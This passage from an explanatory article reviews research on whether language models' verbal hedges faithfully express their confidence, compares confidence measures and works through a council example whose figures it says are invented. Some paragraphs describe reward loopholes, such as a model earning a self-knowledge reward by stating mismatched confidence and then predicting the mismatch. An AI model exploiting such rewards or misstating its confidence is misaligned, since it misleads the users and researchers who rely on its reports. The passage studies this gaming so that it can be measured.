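The reading is still approximate, because the trained model imitates the table imperfectly. A faithfulness score of 0.78 means hedges and confidence differ by 0.22 on average across the confidence bands, or about two rows of the table. The model might therefore write "quite likely" where "likely" or even "possible" belonged.

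The table also applies to only one system. Eikema and colleagues trained another copy of the larger OLMo model with a different set of hedges, and its faithfulness was slightly higher, at 0.80. That copy writes "uncertain" for a confidence of 0.35, where the first would write "somewhat doubtful", and "maybe" for 0.5. A reader has to know which version wrote the answer, and any later training could change the link between hedges and confidence again.

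Moving to a new model or task can also weaken the link between hedges and confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* applied Faithful Uncertainty Tuning to Qwen3-8B. The model's faithfulness on the original measure averaged only 0.58 across the ten datasets, and its accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. The paper proposes a competing method, but it ran Faithful Uncertainty Tuning with the published code and recommended settings. None of these projects has tested hedges in long essays or advice.

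### When the training measure is also the test

Some of the high scores reflect how closely the tests resemble the training. In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the judge's instructions contain example scores that match the training table, such as 0.3 for "unlikely" and 0.4 for "somewhat doubtful". For the second set of hedges, the researchers also replaced the words in those examples. The result shows that a model can learn to use hedges consistently and that a judge given their intended values can interpret them. People who haven't seen those values might understand the words quite differently.

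The reward and the test overlap in metacognitive feedback too, since both compare stated confidence with the consistency of repeated answers. Training can improve that match by changing either the stated confidence or the answers. Both the models' accuracy and its relation to their intrinsic confidence changed, so some of the improvement may have come from more predictable answers rather than from models describing their confidence better.

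The researchers warn that faithfulness metrics don't penalise repeated hedges, which is one reason they left the wording to a separate rewriter. A constant hedge can also score well on the banded measure while carrying no information. A model that always said "possible", read as 0.5, would score 0.75, higher than the trained Tülu model's 0.71.

The revised score is inflated even more when a model's confidence has a narrow range. If confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1, a model that always sounds 80% sure scores 0.90.

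The trained models varied their hedges rather than repeating one. The larger OLMo model used all nine hedges in its table, and a partly trained Llama scored 0.71 in the lowest band of confidence and 0.90 in the highest, where a constant hedge of 0.5 would score about 0.55. These details are more convincing than the averages, and anyone reporting a faithfulness score should publish them alongside the score for a constant hedge.

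Rewarding self-knowledge directly creates another loophole. In one variant, the researchers gave models a separate reward for predicting their own faithfulness. They point out that a model could earn this reward in full by stating badly matched confidence figures and predicting the mismatch. Limiting the reward to responses that were already faithful improved the results.

A stronger test would use readers and tasks that played no part in the training. People who have never seen the table could estimate the trained model's confidence from its answers on an unfamiliar kind of task, and a researcher could compare their estimates with resampled answers. If the two still matched, the hedges would convey the model's confidence to ordinary readers as well as to the judge.

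## When is a stance reading worth using beside other measures?

A stance reading is worth using when only the text of a model's answer is available, or when a researcher wants to study the wording itself. A researcher who can still query the model and wants to measure its certainty usually has better options, such as asking it for a numerical confidence estimate, checking the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, or sampling more answers to see whether they agree. With access to the model's internal activity, the researcher can also train a probe, a small program that predicts confidence or truth from that activity.

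| Measure | Access needed | Cost for 200 answers | What it measures | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance reading | The text | Almost nothing for a word list, hours of work for human coders | How sure the wording sounds | Genre and politeness change the count |
| Stated number | Permission to prompt the model | A few extra words per answer | What the model reports about itself | Nearly every number is high |
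| Token probabilities | Figures that many companies don't release | Almost nothing | How predictable the text was | Doubt about phrasing mixes with doubt about facts |
| Resampling, 20 times | Repeated queries | 4,000 new answers, each needing a comparison | How stable the answer is | Errors that the model repeats look certain |
| Probe | Internal activity | Training examples first, then very little | Whatever the training labels recorded | The probe may not work on new subjects |

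Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, describe several kinds of probe. One is trained on labelled statements to tell true from false. Another predicts from a single answer how much resampled answers would differ, which avoids most of the computation of resampling but presumably, like resampling, misses errors the model repeats across answers. Other researchers found a pattern of internal activity that controls how uncertain the wording sounds, so anyone training a probe should check that it hasn't just learned to detect style. Tao and colleagues left probes out of their own tests because users of most deployed models can't see the internal activity.

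### Comparisons on the same questions

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared methods that need only a model's output. It used three sets of open-ended questions and four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. "Ranking" again means how often a right answer scores above a wrong one (0.5 is chance).

| Method | Ranking | Calibration error |
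|---|---|---|
| Verbal expression, one answer | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Stated number, one answer | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Numbers for several candidates, one response | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Agreement between five answers (11 methods) | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Verbal expressions combined over five answers | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Numbers for several candidates, combined over five responses | 0.83 | 0.09 |

In the most successful method, the model divides 100% between several possible answers and "none of the above". For the Mill Lane bridge, it might give 60% to 1931, 25% to 1934 and 15% to neither. This makes the model compare the dates, whereas a single number lets it ignore the alternatives.

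Verbal expressions ranked answers worst when the researchers had only one response. When combined over five responses, the expressions did about as well as the best method based on agreement alone, so they may be a useful addition to resampling. But the researchers used a set list of expressions with preset values, and hedges counted in ordinary prose could do worse.

Tao and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for hedges. They tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam, with another model judging how sure each answer sounded. Hedges beat both stated numbers and token probabilities by roughly 10% on ranking and calibration. Terranova and colleagues found nearly the reverse on a different multiple-choice test, where token probabilities came first, followed by resampling, hedges and stated numbers.

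Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two teams used the token probabilities. Tao and colleagues averaged over all $n$ tokens in the response:

$$\text{confidence} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose "The bridge opened in 1931." has six tokens, and the model gives 0.60 to "1931" and 0.99 to each of the others. The formula gives 0.91, because the five easy tokens raise the score despite the doubt about the date. Terranova and colleagues used only the probabilities of the answer letters, A to D, which don't have this problem.

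Token probabilities no longer did better than hedges when the answer options were removed and the probabilities were averaged over the tokens of free-form answers. Their calibration error was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges. Neither was much use for ranking, with scores of 0.55 and 0.56.

In the study by Tao and colleagues, the judge may also have made the hedges look more useful than they were. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate those responses as very unsure, and many were wrong, so some of the hedges' success at ranking came from the judge detecting bad responses.

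The best measure can also depend on the model. On the hard factual questions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, GPT-5's stated numbers had a ranking score of 0.72, while its hedges scored 0.53 even when the prompt asked for them. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers scored 0.49, while its hedges scored 0.82 when requested and 0.62 otherwise. Researchers should therefore test the measures on a few hundred checkable questions before choosing one for a model.

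A model's stated confidence is often uninformative because it barely varies. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models worked through 10,000 reasoning problems and mostly reported confidence above 90%, although their accuracy differed considerably.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

The way a researcher asks for confidence can also inflate it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models multiple-choice questions and asked how sure they were of each of the four options in turn. In one version, the option appeared in the model's part of the conversation, as though the model had just given that answer. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's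 own:

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Only one option can be right, so a consistent model's four confidences should add up to 100%. For the open-weight models, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on the method. It was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, so attributing them to the user reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

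Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers had inserted all four options, three of them wrong. They also changed "your answer" in the question to "the answer", which may explain part of the effect. The gap was smaller on some other tasks, such as school mathematics problems, where Qwen3-30B's stated percentages differed by less than one percentage point.

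Anyone who asks a model for a number can apply the remedy by pasting the answer into a new user message and asking about it there. A stance reading has no equivalent remedy, because the hedges in an answer always concern the model's own claim. The experiment didn't test hedges in ordinary prose, but the effect it found on the verbal scale is a reason to suspect that such hedges understate doubt.

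Chat formatting affects token probabilities too. For the same six models, the average calibration error of the answer letters was 0.06 before instruction training, 0.19 after it, and 0.22 with the chat format added.

### Does the model know which word fits?

Hedges can also fail to match confidence because the model chooses the wrong word. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this with short stories that leave no doubt about how certain the speaker should be. In one story, a toy is in a red, green or blue box, and the model chooses whether to say it "may" or "has to" be in the blue one. "May" is correct if only the red box has been ruled out, and "has to" is correct if the green box has been ruled out as well.

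Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 51% to 72% of the time, while four with 70 or 72 billion were right 80% to 95% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models made more mistakes when "may" was correct, so they tended to claim more than the evidence supported. Qwen2-7B got both versions of a story right in 2.4% of pairs, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must usually have chosen the same expression for both.

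In another test, the models had to choose between "I know", "I believe" and "I doubt", and were right only 36% to 73% of the time. The answer key may have been too strict, because it required "believe" for a well-supported prediction about where a character would look for a pear, and some people would accept "know".

The researchers didn't test people on these stories, but adults scored 97% to 100% on a similar task in an earlier study. The models date from 2024, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 95% on the toy stories, 13 points higher than its predecessor. Current leading models may therefore have little trouble with such words, but the results still matter for anyone reading text from older or smaller models.

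### Old text, changes in style and readers' beliefs

Suppose a council saved every answer its chatbot gave in 2024, and the company has since withdrawn the model. The council can't resample those answers or recover probabilities it didn't save, but it can still read the hedges in the text. It could check some of the claims marked "probably", find out how often they were right, and use that rate for unchecked claims on similar subjects, though the rate wouldn't show how sure the model had been.

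Stance readings also suit studies of how a model's style changes. A researcher can put the same questions to each version with the same settings and count the same markers. If the average falls from 2 hedges per answer to 0.5, the model's writing has changed, whether or not its confidence has. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* similarly compared the registers of uncertain language that six models used in different subjects.

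Wording is the right thing to measure when researchers want to know what readers will believe, because readers never see the model's internal confidence. The result should include how much readers disagree. In the ratings that Terranova and colleagues collected from native speakers, the average range of confidence for an English answer was 39% to 61%. For 11 of the 80 English answers, including "I guess d", the readers' ranges fell into separate groups with no overlap, although in eight of these only one reader's range was separate from the rest. A quarter of the Japanese answers divided readers in this way.

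### A worked example with 200 answers

Suppose the council has a new chatbot and wants to know whether its hedges are informative. The figures in this example are invented.

Before seeing any results, the council decides to test whether the model's confidence in an answer's main claim is lower when the answer hedges that claim. It also decides that a difference in confidence of less than 0.10 would be too small to matter. If it set this limit after seeing the results, it could choose one that made them look good.

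It then writes 100 questions, half about well-documented bridges and half about obscure ones. The model answers each question twice, once as a chat reply and once as a paragraph for a formal report, which makes 200 answers. The prompts don't mention tone or certainty. Each hedged answer is compared with the unhedged answers in the same genre about the same group of bridges. Otherwise, hedges could look informative only because the model hedges more about obscure bridges.

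Two people code a random sample of 50 answers by function. They mark an answer "yes" only if a hedge expresses doubt about the answer's main claim. "The bridge probably opened in 1931" counts, but "You might want to visit the archive" doesn't, because its hedge is only polite. Both coders say yes to 16 answers and no to 27, and they disagree about seven. One coder says yes 20 times and the other 19 times. With those totals, chance would produce 52.4% agreement. The coders agree on 86% of the answers, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.71.

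This level of agreement is good enough to continue. The coders settle their seven disagreements, clarify the rule and divide the other 150 answers between them, without seeing any confidence scores. If kappa had been 0.4, they would have had to rewrite the rule and test it on a new sample.

The council then estimates the model's confidence in each main claim by resampling each answer 20 times.

| Answers | Average confidence, doubt hedge | Average confidence, no doubt hedge | Difference (95% interval) |
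|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies, all | 0.68 (40 answers) | 0.86 (60 answers) | 0.18 (0.10 to 0.26) |
| Chat replies, well-documented bridges | 0.80 (10 answers) | 0.91 (40 answers) | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| Chat replies, obscure bridges | 0.64 (30 answers) | 0.76 (20 answers) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Report paragraphs, all | 0.79 (70 answers) | 0.81 (30 answers) | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) |

Each interval comes from the standard error of a difference between two averages. For all the chat replies, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups, this is

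$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{40} + \frac{0.20^2}{60}} \approx 0.041$$

and the interval extends about twice that far on either side of 0.18.

The difference in the chat replies shrinks by about a third when the council compares bridges of the same type. The two matched differences average 0.115, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.20. The council can say that, for this version of the model and this prompt, chat replies with a doubt hedge have lower average confidence. It can't be sure that the difference reaches 0.10, the minimum it had set as worth acting on.

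A hedge in a particular reply is not enough to conclude that the model was unsure of it. If confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.18 within each type of bridge, a randomly chosen hedged reply will have lower confidence than a randomly chosen unhedged one of the same type only about 67% of the time.

The report paragraphs contain far more doubt hedges than the chat replies, yet average confidence is about 0.80 in the reports and 0.79 in the chat. The extra hedges therefore seem to come from the genre and aren't good evidence that the model is less sure of what it writes in reports. The interval for the reports doesn't rule out a weak link between hedges and confidence, but the link seems weaker than in the chat replies. The two overall differences are 0.16 apart, with an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.28, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

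These results don't show whether the hedged claims were more often false, because nobody checked the facts, and they don't measure candour.

If the company withdraws this version, the council can still apply the chat result to replies it saved, as long as they came from the same prompt and covered similar questions. Staff could check the hedged replies first. They should also check some unhedged ones, because 20 of the 50 replies about obscure bridges had no doubt hedge, and the model's average confidence in those was only 0.76.
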